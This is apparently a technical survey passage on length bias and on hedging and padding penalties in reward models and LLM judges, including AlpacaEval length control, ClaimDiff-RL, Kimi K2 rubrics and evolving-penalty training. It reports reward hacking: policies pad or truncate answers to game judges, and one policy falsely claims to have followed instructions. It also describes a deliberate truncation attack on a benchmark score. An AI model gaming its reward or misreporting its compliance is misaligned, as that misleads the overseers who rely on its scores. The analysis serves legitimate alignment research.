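*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, which controls for length by having the judge compare a model's answer with a reference answer of similar length. The reference answers are written to several target lengths, from 200 to 1,000 words.

Setting the length term to zero also removes any advantage that came from useful content. Subtracting a length curve from a reward model's scores has the same weakness. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

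### Moving the controlled score

Developers can still shift a length-controlled win rate by changing how much a model writes. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* describes a Llama 3 8B model trained to obey word limits. When the researchers changed only the requested length, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval varied between 23% and 29%. That range is more than twice the 2.5-point gain that Zhao and colleagues reported for their reward model in Best-of-8.

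The researchers attribute the problem more to vague questions than to the regression. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages, so without more context there is no correct length at which to compare answers.

Some of that variation in the score may be deserved, since a strict word limit can force a model to leave out things that matter. The raw win rate also changes much more with the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two other corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the difference in length, and the other averages the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's.

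| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Relative spread across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Longer and shorter answers averaged | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column reports a deliberate attack in which Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple regression attributes the losses to the short length and predicts that full-length answers would have won. The attack raised the score from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%, and the penalty on φ reduced it to 12.2%. The length-controlled score does best on the first two tests, but dividing by a function of length resists truncation better. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing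 models at equal length is a simplifying assumption, and that their correction doesn't remove a judge's other biases. One of these biases is still large. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* instead states a length limit in the prompt. Its version of AlpacaEval takes answers from three strong models and uses the shortest as the baseline and its word count as the limit. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo lost 49% of its comparisons this way. Models can't gain by padding past the limit, but length may still affect results below it. None of the remaining answers is longer than the baseline, and the judge compares them without correcting for length, so a judge biased towards longer answers will favour models that write up to the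 limit.

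## Penalties on hedging, disclaimers and padding

Caveats and padding are harder to count than tokens because developers must first decide which wording qualifies. They do this with a list of phrases, written rules that a judge model applies, or rules that another model writes during training. Any of these methods can also penalise wording that the reader needs. The risk is greater with hedging than with length, because many reward models already give hedged answers lower scores.

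### A word list with a free allowance

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long descriptions of images. The policy writes eight captions for each image, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each one with a reference caption that Gemini wrote earlier. The judge lists the points on which the two captions differ, checks each point against the image, and records the errors on both sides with a severity from 1 to 3. In the main version, with D differences and severity weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6, the reward is

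R = ½ − ½ · (policy's weighted errors − reference's weighted errors)/(1.6 · D).

A caption that does as well as the reference gets 0.5.

Under such a reward, a policy can avoid errors by writing "possibly red" or "red or orange" instead of "red". The researchers counter this in two ways. They instruct the judge to count vague wording as an error when the image settles the matter, and to accept it when the image really is unclear. The judge may even class an unneeded hedge as a hallucination, the most severe type of error. Then a program searches the caption for a fixed list of phrases and discounts the reward:

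R ← R · exp(−0.1 · max(0, n − q)).

Here n is the number of matches and q is the number allowed without penalty, which is one for every full 90 words. The list includes hedges ("possibly", "seems"), approximations ("about", "roughly"), alternatives ("X or Y") and admissions of doubt ("hard to tell"). A 270-word caption is allowed three matches, so one with eight is five over the limit and keeps 61% of its reward.

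The researchers didn't tune the 0.1. They wanted one excess phrase to lower the reward by a noticeable but recoverable amount, yet the reduction is large compared with the rest of the reward. Suppose the judge finds ten differences and the caption's reward is 0.5. A serious false claim then lowers the reward by 0.05, a medium-severity omission by 0.04, and one phrase over the quota by 0.048. Once the policy has used up its quota, stating a doubtful claim firmly loses less reward on average than hedging it, as long as the claim has more than about a 5% chance of being true. The policy can express honest doubt without penalty only within the quota, which depends on the caption's length rather than on how much of the image is unclear.

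The quota also gives the policy an incentive to write longer captions. A 180-word caption with four listed phrases keeps 82% of its reward, while a 360-word caption with the same four keeps all of it. But the judge counts repetition as an error, so the extra words would have to look like new content.

A word list can also penalise words that aren't being used to hedge. The paper describes a filter that exempts harmless uses of "or" but no such filter for "around", which in a caption often gives a position, as in "a fence around the garden". The researchers acknowledge that the policy can also hedge with words that aren't on the list.

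The penalty reduced hedging. Listed phrases fell from 1.75% of words to 0.89%, or from about four to about two in a 250-word caption. The penalty applies only above roughly 1.1%, so the policy ended up close to that threshold.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. On 160 images with human-written captions, the policy made 1.52 false claims per caption with the penalty and 1.60 without it under the same settings, while missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a validation set of 3,000 images, the policy made more errors per caption than the reference captions contained, and the gap grew from 0.52 to 0.68. The smaller test gives no sign that hedges turned into false claims, but the larger one leaves some doubt about the penalty's overall effect. Captioning also suits this kind of penalty because the judge can check the caption against the image and penalise confident errors, but the reward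 has no such check for many of the questions people ask a chat assistant.

### Rules read by a judge model

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), a technical report on a large open model, describes using written rules instead of a word list. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model compares its own responses in pairs against rubrics, which are short written criteria, and the reward comes from the resulting ranking.

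Several core rubrics target padding. They discourage long lists and flattery, and favour succinct answers, with a single clear answer when the user wants the model to choose. Two other rules, which the team calls prescriptive, are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question. The other targets any sentence that explains why the response is good or how well it meets the request.

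The appendix lists only these two prescriptive rules, and neither mentions hedging. Yet according to its limitations section, the prescriptive rules also prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Either the published list is incomplete or the critic applies the rule on self-justification more broadly than its wording suggests.

In the same section, the team acknowledges that the rubrics may favour responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. They attribute this to the ban on self-qualification and the preference for direct, decisive answers. The appendix gives no figures for how often it happens.

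A rule of this kind has no penalty coefficient. The critic may weigh even mandatory rules against its own judgement, so nobody can say how many points an answer loses for a disclaimer, or halve the penalty if answers become overconfident. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, a developer could adjust the penalty by changing its coefficient of 0.1.

Kimi K2's training includes a partial safeguard against confident invention. A separate judge model flags factual claims that the context doesn't support, and its verdicts also serve as a reward. The safeguard is weaker when the model answers from memory than when it works from documents or tool results, because there may be no text to check its claims against.

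Other researchers have since observed the habit that the rule against self-justification addresses. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) compared policies trained with different rubric-based reward models. Among the reward models that judge responses in pairs, the one that best predicted people's preferences produced a policy whose responses claimed to follow the instructions. That policy scored lower than the model it started from on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

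Liu and Wang let the judge check such claims instead of banning them. Their judge scores each response separately and can run a short Python program to test anything computable, such as a word limit or a forbidden term. A response shouldn't get credit for merely claiming to be under 200 words. The approach works for padding that breaks a stated limit, but no program can calculate whether a caveat was necessary.

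A developer could also correct the judge without adding a counter-bias, by instructing it not to reward length or confident wording and not to penalise brevity.

One neutral clause may not be enough, however, as a baseline in *ClaimDiff-RL* shows. The judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10 and was told not to reward length or flowery style for its own sake. But it was also told to punish hallucination more than omission, and to punish strategic hedging. The policy's captions became much shorter and left out more facts. No instruction asked for brevity, but a caption that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The policy's average score on a public captioning test fell from 69.5 to 67.9 when the judge saw a reference caption, and to 65.8 when it didn't.

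### Penalties written during training

Fixed rules cover only the habits that developers thought of in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model add rules as new habits appear. The reward for a response is

reward model's score − 0.5 · (number of active penalties the response triggers).

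Every five training steps, a large model called the proposer reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts. It is also given their reward-model scores, whether each one scored above or below the average for its prompt, and the penalties already in force. It must find flaws that the reward model seems to reward, and describe each one so that a judge can recognise it in a single response. Its instructions are to leave good qualities alone and to return an empty list if it finds nothing new.

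A proposed penalty can take effect only if the proposer finds the flaw in responses to at least two prompts and a second pass finds no active penalty that already covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty takes effect per round. A smaller model then judges every response against the whole list of penalties, and a penalty is removed once no sampled response triggers it. The procedure does not include human approval or a test of whether a penalty improves the responses.

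Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the first, the model writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model is based on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, it writes short stories. The table gives scores on outside benchmarks, which run from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
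|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. The penalties prevented most of that decline, though stopping early would have achieved part of the same benefit more easily. Averaged over the last 50 steps, the penalised counselling model scored 0.45 points higher than the unpenalised one. Choosing the unpenalised run's best checkpoint would have closed 0.30 points of that gap.

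The counselling gain was also concentrated in one criterion. Scores for natural, unformulaic communication rose from 2.52 to 3.66, which accounts for half of the overall improvement, while the four other criteria rose by 0.19 to 0.35. This criterion covers repeated phrases and templated structure, which many of the penalties target. The proposer model also served as the benchmark's judge, but the lead was at least as large when either of two other models rated the same conversations. The experiments compare the method only with training on the reward model alone, so they can't show whether an evolving list works better than a good fixed one.

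Most of the 20 counselling penalties concern padding, which they describe by function rather than length. One applies when a reply restates the patient's words for three or more sentences before asking a question. Others apply when a reply explains how an exercise works without being asked, or asks several questions at once. A long reply that adds something useful can in principle avoid all of them.

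The descriptions overlap more than the second check should allow. Penalties accepted at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177 all concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. When two or more were active, a response could lose 0.5 points more than once for the same habit, so the strength of the correction depended partly on how many times the proposer had described that habit.

Two of the counselling penalties target hedging. One, accepted at step 87, applies to disclaimers before an observation, such as "My hunch — and tell me if this misses the mark". The other, from step 112, applies to questions softened with phrases such as "if you're up for it". A similar penalty appeared when the researchers trained on longer exchanges with a simulated patient.

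In counselling, these hedges invite the patient to disagree with an interpretation. The first penalty the system accepted, at step 5, already discouraged telling patients what they had realised before they had agreed to it. If both penalties are active, the model can lose 0.5 points for an interpretation whether it states it plainly or softens it. The safest course is to ask a question instead, and the sample replies from the penalised model mostly do that.

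Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the rejected one triggered at least one, added them to the original 30,000, and retrained. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and policies trained on it alone still declined on the benchmark. Most of the penalties found in the next run were new, but those for stacked questions and long restatements came back. One of the new penalties targeted replies that were too short, such as a bare "Night." at the end of a conversation. Many of the original penalties concern excess words, so the new comparisons may have taught the reward model to favour brevity.

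### A bias that already points the other way

A length penalty usually offsets a reward model's bias towards long answers. An anti-hedging penalty makes sense in the same way only if the reward model is biased towards hedging, but the evidence suggests that reward models are biased against it on factual questions.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions about common sense, mathematics and general knowledge. They compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five ranked the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

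The exact solution for KL-regularised training shows how an added penalty compounds this bias. Suppose the reference policy hedges half its answers to a difficult question, the reward model takes 0.3 points off for hedging, and β is 0.1. Training then reduces the share of hedged answers to 4.7%. A further penalty of 0.15 points reduces it to 1.1%. A neutral correction would add 0.3 points to hedged answers to keep the share at one half.

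Fein and colleagues corrected the bias against hedging with the same kind of linear probe they used for verbosity, built this time from hedged and plain versions of the same answer. The correction raised the scores of hedged answers relative to plain ones. Afterwards, a reward model still preferred plain wording on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, but it preferred hedged wording where it had been wrong, at least for the one hedging phrase used to build the probe.

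The counselling penalties suggest that reward models can also favour hedging. The proposer looked for flaws in replies that the reward model had scored above average, and found hedging among them. This is weak evidence, since two prompts were enough to support a penalty, but psychologists may well prefer a tentative tone that someone grading factual answers would dislike. A developer therefore has to measure whether the reward model favours or penalises hedging on the relevant task before adding a term. In principle, this is a simple test using pairs of answers that differ only in their hedges, with correct and incorrect answers analysed separately.

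*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al.) found that reward models favour high stated confidence, and proposed two corrections that push in the opposite direction from an anti-hedging penalty. One retrains the reward model on comparisons with a confidence score attached to each answer. The reward model learns to score high confidence above low for the answer people chose, and the reverse for the answer they rejected. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the reward during PPO. Stating high confidence raises the reward for answers that score above a running average of past rewards and lowers it for answers that score below.

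In tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with six datasets, both versions reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, while performance stayed close to that of ordinary PPO. Neither version needs extra labels that say which answers are correct. They instead use people's choices or the reward model's scores as a proxy for correctness, so a wrong answer that scores well still earns a bonus for confidence. A stated confidence score is easier to read than a hedge in the middle of a paragraph, which a judge would first have to find and interpret.

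### When a hedge is the best answer

Readers lose nothing when an answer drops unnecessary length, but dropping a hedge changes what the answer claims. Whether that change helps them depends on how likely the answer is to be right.

Suppose a plain answer is worth +1 if right and −1 if wrong. A hedged answer is worth +0.6 if right, because the reader relies on it less, and −0.3 if wrong, because the reader had a warning. Abstaining is worth 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average values are

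- plain: 2p − 1
- hedged: 0.6p − 0.3(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.3
- abstaining: 0.

Hedging beats abstaining when p is above 0.33 and beats a plain answer when p is below 0.64, so it is the best choice between those values.

If 0.15 is subtracted from every hedged answer, its average value becomes 0.9p − 0.45. This is above zero only when p is greater than 0.5 and above the plain answer's value only when p is less than 0.5, so there is no longer a range in which hedging is best.

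| Chance of being right | Plain | Hedged | Hedged, with penalty | Abstain | Best choice without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.27 | 0 | abstain → abstain |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.06 | −0.09 | 0 | hedge → abstain |
| 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.24 | +0.09 | 0 | hedge → plain |
| 0.9 | +0.80 | +0.51 | +0.36 | 0 | plain → plain |

When the policy has a 60% chance of being right, it now gives a plain answer, which is wrong two times in five. At 40%, it gives no answer, although a hedged one would have helped. If the chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best policy without a penalty hedges on 30% of questions. With the penalty, the best policy gives no answer to just over half of those questions and a plain answer to the rest. The share of plain answers that are wrong rises from 18% to 25%.

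A reward can penalise hedging without a term specifically for it. A reward model that scores hedged answers 0.15 points lower removes the same range before a developer adds any penalty. A length penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens does too if the hedge takes 15 tokens, since it also deducts 0.15 points.

A penalty that depends on whether the answer is right does less damage. In the next table, only the adjustments to the hedged answer change.

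| Adjustment to hedged answers | Value if right | Value if wrong | Hedging is best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.60 | −0.30 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| −0.15 always | +0.45 | −0.45 | never |
| −0.15 if right, 0 if wrong | +0.45 | −0.30 | 0.40 to 0.56 |
| −0.15 if right, +0.15 if wrong | +0.45 | −0.15 | 0.25 to 0.61 |

Penalising only the hedges on correct answers narrows the hedging range but doesn't eliminate it. The last row resembles the correction by Leng and colleagues, since it favours confidence in good answers and doubt in bad ones. It discourages hedging at the top of the range, where the model is likely to be right, and encourages it further down, where the model would otherwise have stayed silent. At that lower end, the policy now gives hedged answers that are wrong up to three times in four, and readers would have been better off with no answer.

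The judge's instructions in *ClaimDiff-RL* are closest to the third row, because they penalise a hedge only when the image resolves the uncertainty. The paper's word list works like the second row once the policy has used up the quota, and so does a rule that prohibits disclaimers whether or not the doubt is real.

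## When answers become too short

Padding and useful detail both make an answer longer, so a correction for length can remove either. The best evidence that a correction has gone too far would be that a policy trained with it writes shorter and worse answers than one trained without it. Studies more often report a change in a reward model's scores on stored answers, which may not carry over to what a policy writes.

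### Giving up a preference that raters had

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested two neutral corrections on the WebGPT comparisons. The first, from Singhal and colleagues, balances the data so that the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. The second, ODIN, is the reward model with separate heads for quality and length. Bu and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, lets the effect of length vary with the question.

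The table separates pairs where raters chose the longer answer from pairs where they chose the shorter one. The last column is an estimate that assumes raters chose the longer answer in 59% of pairs, the share that the uncorrected model's figures imply.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, longer answer chosen | Errors, shorter answer chosen | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | – | – | – | 59% |
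| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 74% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 60% |

Both neutral corrections more than doubled the error rate on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because a model that picks the longer answer less often will make more mistakes on these pairs. The adaptive model also made more mistakes on them. The corrected models picked the longer answer about half the time, roughly as a model that ignores length would, so the corrections did not reverse the bias by much.

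The drop in overall accuracy is more informative. The two corrected models did about as well as a rule that always picks the longer answer, which would be right in about 59% of pairs. The corrections had removed a useful clue to raters' choices, and the models had learned little to replace it. Both corrections also lowered accuracy in four tests with other datasets or base models, by 3.6 to 6.5 points in three and by less than half a point in the fourth. As with FiMi-RM, though, less agreement with raters doesn't prove that a reward model is worse, because raters may have chosen some answers only for their length.

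### Shorter answers that lost

Bu and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO on each reward model. GPT-4o compared the other policies' answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. The last three columns give the percentages of wins, ties and losses against that policy.

| Policy | Average length | All questions | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer |
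|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | 16–34–50 | 12–36–52 | 20–32–48 |
| Uncorrected | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25–30–45 | 20–24–56 | 30–36–34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28–41–31 | 26–34–40 | 30–48–22 |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37–35–28 | 40–30–30 | 34–40–26 |

With balanced data, PPO harmed the policy itself as well as changing the score. Answers became much shorter than before and lost far more often than they won. Nearly all of that deficit came from questions where raters had chosen the longer answer.

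The other differences are less certain. Every percentage for the two groups of questions is an even number, which suggests that each group had 50 questions. In a test of that size, 45 losses to 25 wins is unlikely to be due to chance, but ODIN's 31 to 28 and the adaptive method's lead of 37 to 28 easily could be. GPT-4o may also rate longer answers more highly, which would exaggerate the damage.

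The balanced reward model penalised length only slightly. Its scores had a rank correlation of −0.11 with length, compared with 0.51 for the uncorrected model. But the researchers set the KL coefficient at 0.007, which did little to stop the policy from exploiting even a small penalty. In the Gaussian example with a standard deviation of 80 tokens, a reward that falls by 0.01 points per 100 tokens would shorten the optimal policy's average answer by 91 tokens at that setting. PPO may stop well short of that optimum, but a correction that looks close to neutral in the reward model can still shorten answers a lot.

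Answers shorter than the starting model's aren't always worse, as Singhal and colleagues' own test of balanced data on technical questions showed.

### Rewarding length on some questions

Bu and colleagues' remedy is to put back some of the reward for length, by an amount that depends on the question. Like ODIN, their reward model gives each answer a quality score Q and a length score S. A third head reads only the prompt and produces a weight w, and the reward is

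Q + w · S.

Suppose a short answer has Q = 2.0 and S = 0.2, and a long one has Q = 1.9 and S = 0.8. With a total score of Q + wS, the short answer scores higher at w = 0.1 (2.02 to 1.98), and the long one scores higher at w = 0.5 (2.3 to 2.1). The researchers' own examples are a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where people tend to want detail, and a question about what gives garlic its spice, where a direct answer is enough.

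Their test data don't quite match this idea, because a question counts as "length-sensitive" whenever raters chose the longer of its two answers, even if for some other reason. In a separate check using Reddit questions about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, the researchers lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. People's preference for length differed between these topics, and the adaptive model followed the differences more closely than ODIN did.

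The remedy also brings back part of the original problem. On a question with a high weight, a policy can still earn reward by padding, because S rises with length whether or not the extra text is useful. The weights come from raters' choices, including any based on length alone. The adaptive policy's answers were 15% longer than before PPO. The adaptive reward model was a point more accurate than the uncorrected one in the main test, but 0.3 and 1.2 points less accurate with the two other base models tested.

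### A correction that changes sign within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the typical score for an answer's length from its score, while Fein and colleagues' linear probe removes a verbosity direction from the reward model's activations. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked their highest-scoring answer, with and without the corrections. The researchers fitted the corrections on separate prompts, then tested them on 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 maths problems from GSM8K.

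On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length, the usual measure of its success, from 0.316 to 0.037. But Best-of-64 compares only answers to the same prompt, and the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations, followed by the length-controlled win rate of the answers picked after each correction against those picked with the original scores.

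| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, probe | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
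| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration made all three Skywork models switch from favouring long answers to favouring short ones. The AllenAI model already leaned towards short answers within prompts, and calibration strengthened that tendency. The probe brought every correlation closer to zero without changing its sign.

A reversed correlation did not reliably mean worse answers. After calibration, the smallest Skywork model had the strongest preference for short answers in the table, yet its picks improved slightly. The AllenAI model with the probe had the worst result, even though its correlation had fallen almost to zero. Calibration lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others, and every result was within 1.8 points of an even split. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that length-controlled win rates can also shift when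 only the length of the answers changes.

On GSM8K, calibration instead left all five reward models favouring longer answers within prompts. For the four newer models, the correlation was larger than before, at between +0.07 and +0.15. This is probably because, as suggested earlier for the step-by-step grader, hard problems get longer solutions and lower scores, which makes the fitted curve slope downwards.

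Suppose two answers to an easy problem take 100 and 140 tokens and both score 3, while two answers to a hard problem take 300 and 340 tokens and both score 1. Length makes no difference within either pair, but a straight line fitted to all four scores falls by 0.96 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line puts the longer answer in each pair ahead by 0.38 points. The AlpacaEval reversals require the opposite pattern, in which prompts that call for long answers also get higher scores, making the pooled curve too steep for comparisons within a prompt.

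The effects on accuracy were mostly small. Calibration lowered the average share of correct GSM8K answers from 62.1% to 61.2%, mainly because the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probe raised the average to 62.8%, almost entirely because the old DeBERTa model improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

The probe therefore has the better record, with higher win rates for four of the five reward models and no marked loss on maths. But three of the re-test's five authors also developed the probe, and the re-test used calibration only at full strength with untuned settings. Weaker calibration might have avoided some of the reversals. The re-test shows that a correction can change which answers users would receive from Best-of-N, but it trained no policy, so it doesn't show what one would learn from the corrected reward.

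### Reasoning that stops early

A penalty on reasoning length can also give a model an incentive to stop before it has solved the problem. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a penalty on every step creates this incentive, and that no single penalty suits problems that need different amounts of work.

The table shows two invented problems with a penalty of 0.005 points per 100 tokens. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The last three columns give the average reward.

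| Attempt | Chance of being right | No penalty | Every answer penalised | Only correct answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either problem, give up at once | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem A, 2,000 tokens | 22% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Problem A, 8,000 tokens | 30% | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| Problem B, 2,000 tokens | 6% | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Problem B, 8,000 tokens | 30% | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.18 |

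Without a length penalty, the long attempt is best on both problems. If the penalty applies to every answer, the short attempt becomes best on problem A and giving up becomes best on problem B. Exempting wrong answers removes the reason to give up, so the long attempt is again best on B. The short attempt is still best on A, though it is 8 points less accurate than the long one.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* recommends a discount factor instead, which reduces the reward for a correct answer the later it arrives. Giving up then never has a higher expected reward than an attempt that might succeed. But because longer correct answers earn less, a policy may still choose the short attempt on problem A.

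*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that the trade-off this arithmetic predicts affects trained policies, not just scores. It tested penalty coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2 with two length-reward designs. Larger coefficients shortened responses faster, but they also lowered training accuracy faster and worsened the balance between length and accuracy in evaluation.

The paper also found that longer responses were more often wrong early in training, so accuracy rose as responses got shorter. This link later weakened, but the penalty kept favouring shorter responses. The paper attributes the change to the policy first dropping redundant reasoning and later starting to drop reasoning it needs. A penalty coefficient that suits the first thousand steps may therefore be too high for the next thousand.

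*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) attributes part of the loss to a mismatch between the length penalty and problem difficulty. When the penalty applies only to correct answers, they earn the least reward on the problems that need the most work.

### Shortcuts on a task outside training

A policy can also save tokens by switching to a less careful method. Luc Feron and a co-author looked for this in the LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl*. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with a version of GRPO, and gave it the reward

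accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z)),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than the average correct one in its group. At α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8 and a very long one earns about 0.6. Wrong answers earn nothing, whatever their length.

They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps at α = 0.4, accuracy had fallen to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, the trained model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. It chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as the length of each step. When the researchers asked it to work step by step, it went back to checking every word.

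The drop is about 2.3 standard errors and was measured on a single text. The spelling test also compares the penalised model with the model before any training, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of 100 steps of maths training. Other checks showed less damage. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, though the researchers sampled only one answer per problem at each checkpoint. On a benchmark of real conversations, the model was no more likely to give too little information, at least with a penalty of this strength that applied only to correct maths solutions.

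### Penalties that ease off

Several remedies keep a length penalty but weaken it when accuracy is at risk. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty coefficient during training, penalising length heavily while accuracy holds and easing the penalty when answers become too short. The paper reports more than 50% fewer tokens at comparable accuracy on maths benchmarks, whereas training with a fixed coefficient could collapse.

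*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes two safeguards. ASRR applies its length penalty only after the model has reached a target accuracy, which protects problems the model hasn't yet learned to solve. Light-R1 limits the reward for short correct answers, even on problems the model has learned, so that their length doesn't collapse early in training.

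With such adjustments, models can reason more briefly without losing accuracy on hard problems. Liu et al. (2026), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping*, report a gain of 5.3 on AIME 2024 with 64% fewer tokens. Their length reward changes during training and with problem difficulty, and they tested it on five models ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues also adjusted their penalty for difficulty, but their models scored lower on AIME than models trained with plain GRPO, so the adjustment alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

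### Models that can't use a larger budget

A model trained to be brief may also fail to benefit when a user later allows it more tokens. The Kimi Team (2026) calls this "length-overfitting" in *Kimi K2.5*, and has observed that models trained under rigid token budgets often keep to truncated patterns of reasoning and can't use extra tokens to solve complex problems. An evaluation at the training budget would miss this, because the model might do well there and fall behind only at larger budgets.

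The team's remedy, called Toggle, switches between two rewards every m training iterations. One phase uses the usual reward and allows responses up to the maximum length. In the other phase, a response that exceeds the problem's length budget gets zero reward, even if it is correct. This limit applies only when the model's average accuracy on the problem is above a set threshold. The team sets each budget once, at the start of training, from a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct responses.

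Suppose the budget for a problem is 7,000 tokens and the threshold is 60%. If the model solves the problem 80% of the time, a correct response of 7,100 tokens earns 0 in the budget phase and 1 in the other phase. If the model solves it 50% of the time, the same response earns 1 in both. A correct response of 3,000 tokens earns no more than one of 6,900, so there is no incentive to cut below the budget. The budgets also stay fixed as the model's answers get shorter.

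The team tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Toggle shortened its output by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance, and the model repeated fewer checks and mechanical calculations. Training only on maths and programming also shortened answers on science and general-knowledge benchmarks, with slight losses in performance.

These results show that Toggle shortens reasoning with little loss in performance, but not that it fixes length-overfitting, which the team describes without giving figures. To test this directly, researchers could train one model with Toggle and another with a rigid budget, then compare how much each improves with a larger token allowance.

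### Thin answers from rewards for accuracy

An answer can lose content even when the reward has no length term. If the reward penalises false claims more than missing facts, a policy can score higher by leaving things out, as in the *ClaimDiff-RL* baseline whose captions became much shorter.

A simple calculation shows how much such a reward discourages. Suppose a correct claim earns a points, a false one costs b points, and the policy's claim has a probability p of being right. Including the claim raises the average reward only if

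a · p > b · (1 − p), or p > b/(a + b).

If the penalty for a false claim equals the reward for a correct one, the policy should include any claim that is more likely right than wrong. Tripling the penalty means it should leave out any claim with less than a 75% chance of being right. That threshold may be sensible for a medical answer, but it would remove useful detail from a list of holiday ideas.

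Rewarding the share of claims that are correct is harsher still. The best answer then makes only the claim the policy is surest of, because adding any less certain claim lowers the expected share.

Penalising omissions as well offsets the pressure to say less. If the judge deducts c points for each true fact left out, a claim is worth including when p > b/(a + b + c). With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2, the threshold falls from 75% back to 50%. But to apply this penalty, the judge needs a list of the facts a complete answer would contain, and no such list exists for most open questions.

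## When the pressure moves to overconfidence, refusal or evasion

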